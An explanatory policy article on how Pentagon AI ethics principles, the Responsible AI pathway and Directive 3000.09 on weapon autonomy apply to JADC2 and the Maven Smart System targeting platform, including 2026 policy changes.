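# Pentagon AI ethics and weapon-autonomy policies as applied to joint command and control (JADC2)

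## JADC2 and the software that carries it

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the US Department of Defense's effort to connect the sensors, headquarters and weapons of all the armed services through shared data and AI-enabled software. "Command and control" means how commanders direct their forces, and the "domains" are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The department, commonly called the Pentagon and also called the Department of War by the present administration, has worked on JADC2 since 2019. In 2023 it added "Combined" to the front of the name, making it CJADC2, to signal that the United States fights alongside allies (Demarest, 2023, *Why 'JADC2' needs yet another 'C,' according to Pentagon officials*).

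Three Pentagon policies might govern the AI in JADC2: the five AI Ethical Principles of 2020 (the Principles), the 2022 plan for implementing them (the Pathway), and Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems (the Directive), which the Pentagon reissued in 2023. How far each applies depends on what the software does in practice.

### A concept spread over many programmes

The services bought their sensors and command systems separately, often with custom data formats, and many of those systems cannot exchange data. An Air Force drone may detect a target that an Army battery is best placed to hit, but have no direct way to send it the data. Analysts instead read the output of several systems and type it into another by hand, which the military calls "swivel chair" analysis, according to *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 report by GAO, Congress's audit office. According to a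 Congressional Research Service report republished by USNI News (2022), the Pentagon's preferred analogy for JADC2 is the ride-sharing company Uber. Uber links an app for riders to an app for drivers and matches them, and JADC2 would similarly match targets with weapons.

In March 2022, nearly a year after Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin signed the full JADC2 strategy, the Pentagon released an eight-page public version. Breaking Defense (2022) called it "a bit of a damp squib" because it gave so little idea of how JADC2 would work. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) divides command into three functions. "Sense" means collecting and combining data from every domain. "Make sense" means analysing that data to understand the battlefield and predict what an enemy will do. The Pentagon expected AI to speed up the commander's decisions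 at this stage, with machines drawing data straight from the sensors. "Act" means making a decision and getting it to the forces that will carry it out.

The Pentagon intended JADC2 as an overlay on programmes that the services and agencies already ran, not as a product. In the summary's words, it "transcends any single capability, platform, or system". Testers can therefore check particular pieces of software against a policy rule, but not JADC2 as a whole.

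The looseness has also made progress hard to judge. Demarest (2024) reported in *Pentagon achieves 'minimum viable' version of CJADC2, Hicks says* that Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had announced a working first version in February 2024. A little over a year later, GAO found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its JADC2 spending or measure what the money achieved. According to the summary in Stars and Stripes (2025), progress was piecemeal and the services worked largely in isolation. Overly strict classification kept command data from the people who needed it, and the officials leading JADC2 told GAO that fixing such problems was outside their purview.

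### Maven Smart System

Meanwhile one piece of software, Maven Smart System, spread very fast. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage with computer-vision models. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main contractor. "Maven" is the whole programme, including the models that recognise objects, and Maven Smart System is the platform on which people see the results and act on them. The fullest public account of the system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

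At Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Relevant data include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. An operator sees a single map, which shows the positions of friendly forces, and can assign tasks and order a strike without leaving the interface. When a vision model finds a possible target in a live feed, a yellow box appears around it. Large language models, added later, answer analysts' questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop possible courses of action. Anthropic's Claude performed these functions until a contract dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons led the Pentagon to tell its vendors to remove it. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply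 models on classified networks.

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to turn the Maven Smart System into a program of record, which gives it its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. In his memo, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), he tied the software directly to JADC2 and asked for a study of whether a JADC2 program office should be its permanent home. He also promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear lines of accountability, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). He gave officials until the end of September to finish the transition. On 22 September, Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, still described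 the deadline as upcoming.

The military has expanded its use of Maven Smart System without waiting for the paperwork. The platform had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The Marine Corps widened its licence on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and the Coast Guard now wants the system too (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon has asked Congress for a combined $2.3 billion for Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, a companion program for matching weapons to targets across a theatre of war.

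It is less clear whether all this adds up to JADC2. In August, sources told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had disclosed very little evidence of command functions moving beyond fragmented deployments (*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). The services also keep building their own versions. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande list the Navy's Project Overmatch, the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, and Project Dynamis, through which the Marines run their Maven licence. The Army has a Maven contract but is also paying teams led by Lockheed Martin and Anduril to develop Next Generation Command and Control. GAO found that program's schedule information inadequate in August, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army's battlefield network modernization plans*. Bondar and Mande call Maven "effectively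 the backbone" of JADC2, but they think it gives commanders a picture of the enemy without the tools to plan missions and direct thousands of drones in real time.

### The kill chain, step by step

A kill chain is the series of steps from noticing a possible target, such as an enemy missile launcher parked at the edge of a wood, to hitting it and checking the result.

The first step is to *detect* the launcher. A satellite or drone takes the image, a vision model marks the launcher, and an analyst looks at what the model has marked. Models do this sorting because there is too much imagery for people to review. The technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite firm, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. People therefore presumably never look at much of what a model leaves unmarked. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco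 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), soldiers recall noticing that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and working with its developers to improve it.

The analyst *identifies* the object by confirming or rejecting the model's label. The software helps by showing the other evidence, such as radar or intercepted signals, on the same map.

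Someone then has to *nominate* the launcher as a target. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, demonstrated this publicly in March 2026, using a few mouse clicks to turn a spot on the map into a detection and move it into a workflow. Probasco writes that units also filter their candidates down to lawful, valid targets at this stage, and she does not describe an algorithm doing this.

The next step is to *prioritise* targets, since a headquarters has more targets than weapons. Public descriptions give the least detail about this step. CSIS describes an algorithm that ranks weapons for a given target, which is different from ranking the targets themselves. Language models that propose courses of action come close to ranking targets. So does a tool made of AI agents that is supposed to offer commanders new target options "within seconds", as Tucker (2026) reported in June in *Agentic-AI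 tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*.

To *match a weapon* to the launcher, the software lists the aircraft, guns or missiles within reach and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, and a person then picks one.

The software then sends the request up the chain of command, where a commander decides whether to *approve* it. The software can move the request quickly. In exercises in 2023, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps took sensitive targets through their special approval review within two hours, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*.

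A firing unit carries out the *strike*. An operator can send the order from the Maven screen, but the weapon and its crew are elsewhere. In the same exercises, the corps passed targets digitally to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds, and through an air operations centre to a B-52, which bombed a range in North Carolina.

Last, analysts *assess* the damage from new imagery, and the platform stores their findings.

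So a person acts at every step on which the public record is clear, and commanders make the final decisions. But the commander who approves the strike on the launcher relies on an image that a model selected, a label that a model suggested, and a list of weapons that an algorithm ranked. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that a platform that shares a picture of the battlefield and one that commands forces are "two fundamentally different things." The official worried that program-of-record status could push Maven from the first role into the second, with units "doing targeting off of it" rather than using it, as they had before, to come up with targets for humans to review.

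### Speed and staffing

The best-known measurement, now dated, comes from Probasco's team, which interviewed members of the 18th Airborne Corps and watched one of its exercises between June 2023 and February 2024. With Maven Smart System, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's cell for urgent targets, which had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in American history. Army leaders then aimed for 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both the targets that a unit chooses and those it dismisses. Spread evenly over a cell of 20, that would leave each person 72 seconds per decision.

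American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the platform existed. An unnamed official from the agency that built Maven's vision models credited language models with a further fivefold gain in targeting speed. Stanley put the campaign's total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. He also said the platform replaced eight or nine separate systems.

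The direction of these numbers is hard to doubt, but their precision is less certain because the officials who supply them run or use the program. The number of targets struck also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were available and how much planning came before the war, and no one has published a comparison that isolates the software's effect. More important for the policies, every figure measures pace. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives no error rates from before or after Maven that would let a reader check this. Training also lags behind use. "Maven's use is being fielded so fast," an Army training lead says in the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, and in 2026 the instructors were still developing a standardised eight-hour block for operators.

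### Software that does not fire

The public summary of the JADC2 strategy mentions neither the Principles nor the Directive, although the Pentagon had adopted the Principles two years earlier and first issued the Directive in 2012. It never uses the word "ethics". The nearest thing to a legal limit is a footnote requiring data collection and use to follow US law and Pentagon policy. The summary's own six "guiding principles" cover matters such as data standards, security and speed.

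The eight-page summary need not repeat every rule that already binds the department, and the full strategy may cover more. But in a passage that bears directly on human control, the Department of Defense expected new AI tools to create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities". In other words, a commander would approve a set of actions in advance, and an event would put that approval into effect. Approval would then come before the particular target was detected.

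Experts disagree about how to classify such software. Probasco calls Maven Smart System a "decision-support system", an aid to people who work under established Army doctrine. But she also names the Directive, a policy about weapons, as the primary Pentagon policy on responsible AI. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to treat software that selects targets and directs weapons as a weapon system in its own right once it can do both without further intervention by an operator, and they expect software to reach that point soon. Maven is command software that fuses data, proposes options and carries orders, but something else releases the munition, which raises the question of which Pentagon rules apply to software of this kind.

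## The 2020 ethical principles and the 2022 Responsible AI pathway

The Principles apply to software like Maven more clearly than any other Pentagon policy does, because they cover all of the department's AI, not only weapons. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted them in February 2020 for "both combat and non-combat functions", according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. In *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, Stanley-Lockman (2021) treats the Principles and the Directive as separate but complementary. She says some command-and-control systems raise ethical questions even though they are not autonomous weapons.

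The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, drafted the original wording. It spent 15 months consulting companies, academics, officials and the public, and published its proposal in October 2019. The Board's supporting document, *AI Principles*, is more useful than the five sentences Esper adopted because it explains what each one would mean in practice. The Pentagon kept the Board's five headings but edited every sentence under them. It changed "should" to "will", which sounds firmer, but softened several of the commitments.

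### What each Principle would mean for a tool that ranks targets

Suppose a headquarters has 200 possible targets and a tool that puts them in order, with a missile launcher at the top.

Under the *responsible* principle, Pentagon personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. The Board had wanted them to be responsible for its outcomes too, but the Pentagon cut the word "outcomes". "Appropriate levels" comes from the Directive and sets no minimum. The Board quoted American diplomats who had argued in 2016 that no single level of judgment suits every system. But it did say that a commander needs information about how the system behaves, relevant training and an understanding of the situation before anyone can hold her responsible for using it. An officer who approves the strike because the tool ranked the launcher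 first, without knowing what raises a target's rank, would not meet these conditions. At the pace the Army was aiming for, the officer would have to know this before the shift began.

The Board also worried that AI systems on opposing sides could escalate a conflict faster than leaders could find a way out of it. It suggested safeguards modelled on stock exchange circuit breakers, such as caps on the force a system may use or several layers of authorisation. The adopted text includes none of this. The bundled, pre-approved authorities that the Pentagon later described in its JADC2 strategy seem at odds with such safeguards.

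The *equitable* principle commits the department to "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". The Board's version said "avoid" rather than "minimize", and referred to bias that could harm people. The Board suspected that this principle would matter more for decisions such as promotions than for combat. It also pointed out that a targeting system needs some bias to select enemy fighters and avoid civilians. But a tool that ranks targets could also have unintended bias, such as ranking a target higher merely because drones had photographed it more often. Someone would have to test for this, and the Pentagon set no limit on how much bias is acceptable.

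The *traceable* principle probably does not require the developer to let an officer see why the launcher came first. The adopted text requires "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates, with auditable methods and data sources. The Board would have required this only of "technical experts", so the Pentagon widened the commitment, and an officer who uses the list every day surely counts as relevant. Still, an officer can understand how a tool works in general without seeing the reasons for a particular result. The Board suggested records of where the training data came from, logs of who used the system and for what, reviews after each deployment, and automatic probes that feed the system hypothetical cases. A developer could supply all of these and still give the officer a list without reasons, although the logs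 would help an investigator afterwards.

To be *reliable*, AI must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. Testers would therefore have to try the ranking tool on the kinds of target and terrain its users will meet, and keep doing so as the software changes. They can check whether a photograph contains a launcher, but nobody has an answer key for which of 200 targets matters most. For decision aids that constantly take in new data, the Board wrote, "there may be no ground truth available to verify the model". JADC2 would also stack AI systems on one another, and the Board warned that such systems interact and that testing them adequately as a whole "may in fact be impossible".

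The *governable* principle requires engineers to build AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or deactivate if it behaves in unintended ways. The Board had specified "human or automated" shutdown and singled out escalatory behaviour, but the Pentagon dropped both phrases. A targeting cell as small as the 18th Airborne Corps's would find it much harder to work without a ranking tool than to switch it off, so an off switch is of little use unless the headquarters has practised without the tool.

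### The Pathway and its results

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered a plan for putting the Principles into practice in 2021 and signed the Pathway in June 2022. It has six tenets:

- governance
- "warfighter trust", meaning the training and testing that give troops grounds to rely on a system
- care throughout the life of a product, including how the Pentagon buys it
- requirements validation, so that the military weighs the risks of AI when it decides what it needs
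- a responsible AI "ecosystem" of allies, companies and universities
- the AI workforce

These include more than 60 tasks, or "lines of effort", each with a lead office. The tasks mostly involve writing guidance, building tools and developing training, and they place few direct limits on what AI may do. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon had just created by merging four organisations, led the work.

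The most concrete product was the Responsible AI Toolkit, which helps project teams identify and track how well their work fits the Principles. The CDAO promises without qualification on its *Responsible AI* page that "We do not develop or deploy AI capabilities unless they are aligned" with the Principles. But the Department of Defense Inspector General's 2024 *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* governance quotes the office calling the Toolkit a "voluntary process". A team could skip the Toolkit and meet the Principles some other way, but an outsider would then have little to go on except the team's word.

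The inspector general found delays in more basic work. Hicks's office had wanted a charter for the CDAO by June 2022, but two years later both the charter and the accompanying AI policy instruction were still drafts. Officials blamed the amount of coordination required and a shortage of staff to publish policy. Some said the lack of final documents had caused confusion about the CDAO's responsibilities. The Pentagon issued a charter in 2024. The inspector general had also planned to examine the AI products the CDAO was buying and developing, but narrowed the evaluation to strategy and policy, so it did not check any product against the Principles.

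Work on the sixth tenet also lagged. GAO recommended that the CDAO assign someone to finish defining and identifying the department's AI workforce, and the Pentagon partially agreed, DefenseScoop reported.

In October 2026, GAO reported that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The projects GAO surveyed included weapons for recognising targets and defeating camouflage, so this more recent evidence is closer to targeting. It is also better evidence than the inspector general's about what happens inside projects, though it does not establish that any of them is unsafe.

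Nobody outside the department can enforce these documents. The Principles carry no penalty of their own, although a soldier who breaks the law of war can face a court-martial. In the 2019 defence act, Congress told the Pentagon to develop ethical policies for AI but did not write these five principles into law, so a later secretary can rewrite or withdraw them. The Board expected that in some contexts "some principles may override others". The Pathway is weaker still because it is a work plan, and an office that misses a task risks little more than criticism from an auditor.

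### "Responsible AI" in the January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a six-page AI strategy memorandum to senior leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026). He redefined "Responsible AI" in a passage headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", followed by "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He banned models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, and told the department to use models free of supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to start putting "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memorandum.

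In 2020, "responsible" meant that people answer for what they do with AI. In the passage, Hegseth wrote about the political slant of models and the terms on which companies sell them, and did not mention the 2020 meaning.

The rest of the memorandum may matter more for command software. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board with power to waive non-statutory requirements. The board could presumably waive a test that exists only because of the Principles. Hegseth also wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test a ranking tool each time its model changes. One of his seven priority projects would develop AI agents for tasks "from campaign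 planning to kill chain execution".

"Any lawful use" is also in tension with "explicit, well-defined uses". The two are compatible in principle, because a contract can permit more uses than testers have approved. But the Pentagon then has to set the limit itself, through the kind of review that Hegseth was telling officials to speed up or remove.

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that Hegseth left AI ethics out of the strategy without explicitly rescinding the earlier policy on human control, and warned that commanders might interpret that policy differently or ignore it. The article calls the policy "meaningful human control", which sounds stricter than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels" of judgment, but the warning applies to either phrase.

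Suppliers have largely accepted the new terms. Eight companies, including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, agreed to "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that in October the Pentagon's contracting policy chief sent acquisition leaders guidance on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI purchases.

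Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits, on the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon demanded use for "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. Neither limit appears in the Principles, so the dispute was about whether a supplier may add its own restrictions. The government argues that elected leaders and the chain of command should decide how the military fights, and that no company should be able to withdraw a tool in the middle of a war. The case for Anthropic is that a company need not sell its product for every lawful purpose, particularly when the buyer interprets the law and can rewrite its own policies.

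The courts have split over the designations. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Neither ruling decides what limits military AI ought to have. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues that Congress should set those limits. He makes this argument in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz's pair of essays for the Council on Foreign Relations.

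### NSPM-11 set against the Principles

President Trump made the government's position in that dispute general policy on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. Its four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation (using commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers), assurance and accountability. The assurance pillar requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum never mentions the Principles, but the two overlap a good deal.

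| 2020 Principle | Nearest match in NSPM-11 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Commanders and agency heads stay accountable | The duties concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, with nothing specific on judgment about targets |
| Equitable | Ban on embedding "ideological bias" | No mention of unintended bias |
| Traceable | Controllability, which includes monitoring a system's operation and outcomes | No duty to understand the technology or keep auditable documentation |
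| Reliable | Reliability and robustness, with testing | Adds performance outside intended conditions; drops "explicit, well-defined uses" |
| Governable | Controllability | "Corrective action" replaces the explicit ability to deactivate |
| No match | Steerability | Adds the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives |

Trump's testing requirements went further than Esper's. The Board used the word "robustness" in 2019, the Pentagon replaced it with "effectiveness", and Trump restored it. He also ordered standard testing methods and plans for an AI test range. A ranking tool that failed in unfamiliar terrain would more clearly fall short of his standard than of Esper's. The most serious loss for command software is traceability, because an officer can monitor a ranking and correct it without learning what produced it.

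Trump also added a means of enforcement against suppliers, which had no equivalent in 2020. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a system or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that the four pillars will become contract requirements. A vendor that broke them could then lose government business. The memorandum creates no comparable penalty for a headquarters that relies too heavily on a ranked list, and its closing provisions rule out any new right enforceable in court.

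The administration defends this policy by arguing that earlier governments "imposed undue bureaucracy" and slowed the military's adoption of AI while its rivals pressed ahead. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents faster adoption and responsible use as parts of the same policy, with clear lines of accountability. The argument about delay has some merit. Leaving a policy instruction in draft does not make troops safer, and the Pentagon took more than two years to charter the office in charge of its AI.

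EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) takes the opposite view. EPIC, a privacy organisation, objects that Trump rescinded a Biden memorandum whose accompanying framework had prohibited some uses of AI, marked others as high-impact and set minimum practices for managing their risks. It is right that the text of NSPM-11 contains no such framework, but Trump also ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, so how strong the objection is depends partly on what that policy contains.

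Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who wrote the other Council on Foreign Relations essay, sees "more continuity than change" and approves of keeping humans in the chain of command accountable. But he thinks accountability works only if the people applying the rules respect institutional checks, and he questions whether anyone trusts this White House to do so. Nguyen is warmer towards the memorandum, which he reads as requiring both speed and safeguards, but he thinks a standard's value is limited by the means to verify it.

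### Whether the Principles still apply, and who looks after them

Neither Hegseth nor Trump withdrew the Principles or the Pathway by name in these memoranda, so the two documents appear to remain formally in force. Both men did order officials to revise existing AI guidance to match the new direction, including, in Trump's case, the Directive. The Pentagon's website now keeps the 2020 announcement in a historical collection, which may just be routine archiving, while an undated Department of the Air Force page still lists the Pathway among its AI strategy documents.

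Staffing is less clear. An organisation chart from the CDAO (2025), dated 13 February, includes a Responsible AI unit. Senior leaders and technical staff then left the office in what DefenseScoop called an exodus. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, into its research and engineering branch. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* criticised the move for treating AI as a research project, and rejected the "false dichotomy" between fast adoption and responsible use. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, says the change has let the office move faster.

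Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth named Cameron Stanley to run the CDAO in January 2026. On its *Organization* page, the CDAO now promises "secure and responsible" systems and describes people as "the ultimate decision-makers". The page does not mention the Principles, the Pathway or a Responsible AI unit. It also lists a project with Indo-Pacific Command that is due to deploy its first AI targeting agents within a year.

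## Directive 3000.09: when targeting software counts as a weapon

The Directive is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can choose their own targets. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in November 2012, when no other country had published anything so detailed. The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023, largely because it must renew, revise or cancel each of its directives within ten years. The White House ordered another update in NSPM-11, due within 90 days (by about 3 September 2026), and yearly reviews after that.

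The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in June that officials were hurrying to write it, but no report of a finished version seems to have followed by early December. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described plans for a four-star headquarters for drones without mentioning a new Directive. This is weak evidence, since the Pentagon may have finished the text without announcing it. Congress should know if it has, because the defense secretary must tell the defense committees about any change to the Directive within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Until a new version appears, the 2023 text is the one to use.

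### What the Directive covers

The current text, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to the design, purchase, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. The difference between the two lies in who picks the target, not in how sophisticated the machine is:

- An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
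- An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon system also lets a person step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.
- *Target selection* means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement.

The Directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines and unexploded ordnance. It also excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", the exclusion that matters for Maven. The Pentagon leaves the definition of "weapon system" to its military dictionary. *Weapons System*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, reproduces the dictionary's wording, which defines the term as a combination of "one or more weapons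 with all related equipment", people, services and means of delivery required for self-sufficiency.

Command software contains no weapon, so by itself it falls outside that definition. But it could be "related equipment" in a combination that includes a rocket battery, if the battery requires it for self-sufficiency. A battery that can fire without Maven does not require it, but one that waits for the software to choose a target and send the order arguably does.

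The Pentagon anticipated much of what Maven does. A weapon can use autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to an operator, prioritise selected targets and time the shot, and still count as semi-autonomous, provided the operator keeps control over the decision to select. But the wording on prioritising covers only "selected targets", meaning ones that somebody has already chosen. A tool that ranks 200 candidates before anyone has chosen influences which ones the officer ever considers. The list of permitted functions is not exhaustive, so this kind of ranking probably fits too, as long as the officer really makes the choice.

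### Human judgment, not a human in the loop

Many people believe the Directive requires a "human in the loop", usually taken to mean a person who approves each engagement. Pentagon officials say this too. In June 2026, one told NOTUS that under the Directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

Directive 3000.09 requires that a weapon's design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not require a human "in the loop", and that phrase appears nowhere in the text. Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the Directive, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the omission was intentional.

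People can exercise that judgment well before the weapon finds its target. Horowitz's example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980. When more missiles are coming in than a person can track, the operator switches the gun to automatic and it picks its own targets. He also imagines an air-to-air missile with an AI seeker that nobody can overrule after a commander authorises the use of force and someone launches it. He thinks both involve human judgment. The Congressional Research Service likewise describes judgment as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than as manual control.

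Horowitz has good reason to avoid the word "loop", because it implies closer supervision than many ordinary guided weapons get. But avoiding it leaves the standard vague. Human Rights Watch (2023), in a review written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of human judgment is appropriate or who decides. An outsider would struggle to show that any particular weapon had broken the rule.

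### Testing and senior review

Every weapon under the Directive, including semi-autonomous ones, must undergo realistic testing against an adaptive enemy, and developers must retest it when the software changes. Testers also look for behaviour nobody anticipated. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the commander's intended time and area, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

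A weapon's technology and data must also, to an appropriate degree, be auditable and "explainable by relevant personnel". This arguably goes further than the traceable principle, which a headquarters could satisfy without learning why the software ranked one launcher first. Whether ranking software counts as part of a weapon system therefore matters even when that system needs no special approval.

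The Directive reprints all five Principles and requires the AI in these weapons to follow both the Principles and the Pathway. Since the Principles already apply to all of the Pentagon's AI, the clause mainly adds a review. Before most autonomous weapons enter formal development, three senior officials must verify that plans exist to keep the AI consistent with the Principles, and they review this again before the weapons are fielded. The Directive requires no equivalent review for command software that is not part of a weapon system.

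Those officials are the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research and engineering. At the second stage, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials also check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets differ substantially from what the officials approved. Research, prototypes and experiments do not need a review.

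The Pentagon exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous use
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms by engaging equipment, not people, in sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again by engaging only equipment
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment

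In 2023 the Pentagon added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and extended the one for bases to networked defences, where the weapon may be far from what it protects. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "The word 'defending' is doing a ton of work", since almost any weapon could count as defending a drone in enemy territory.

The deputy secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation, now requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The requirement also applies to waivers under any successor to the Directive. Until the end of 2029, a separate law requires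 annual reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

### One launcher, three kinds of approval

In the earlier example of the enemy missile launcher at the edge of a wood, command software finds the launcher in drone footage, nominates it as a target and pairs it with a guided rocket. The rocket flies to whatever coordinates it receives.

If an officer approves each target, the rocket and its crew are a semi-autonomous weapon system and need no senior review. As far as the public record shows, the military uses Maven this way today. But it is unclear what counts as selecting a target. At 72 seconds per decision, the pace implied by the Army's old goal, an officer might approve nearly everything the software proposes. The Pentagon requires training and an interface that supports informed decisions, but it sets no minimum time and no test of whether the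 officer considered the target before approving it. It also defines an operator as a person who "operates a platform or weapon system". An officer at a Maven screen clearly fits that definition only if Maven is part of the weapon system. Otherwise, the operator is presumably a soldier at the battery who enters coordinates that somebody else chose.

If an officer approves six launchers that a drone filmed in a wood an hour ago, those launchers are a "specific target group". The weapon is still semi-autonomous, and the software can decide which launcher to hit first. If the officer instead approves every launcher of that model in the valley, they don't count as a specific target group, because the Pentagon expressly excludes general classes and specific types of target. The software would then be selecting the targets, which makes the weapon autonomous and requires senior review unless an exemption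 applies.

Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) describes a harder version of this case. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. Can the swarm hunt for them one by one? The six launchers in our example could also scatter, among others of the same model that the officer never saw. The rule requiring the system to stop or ask the operator helps if the launchers leave the intended area. But if the officer drew a large area and they stay inside it, the Directive doesn't settle whether they are still the group she approved.

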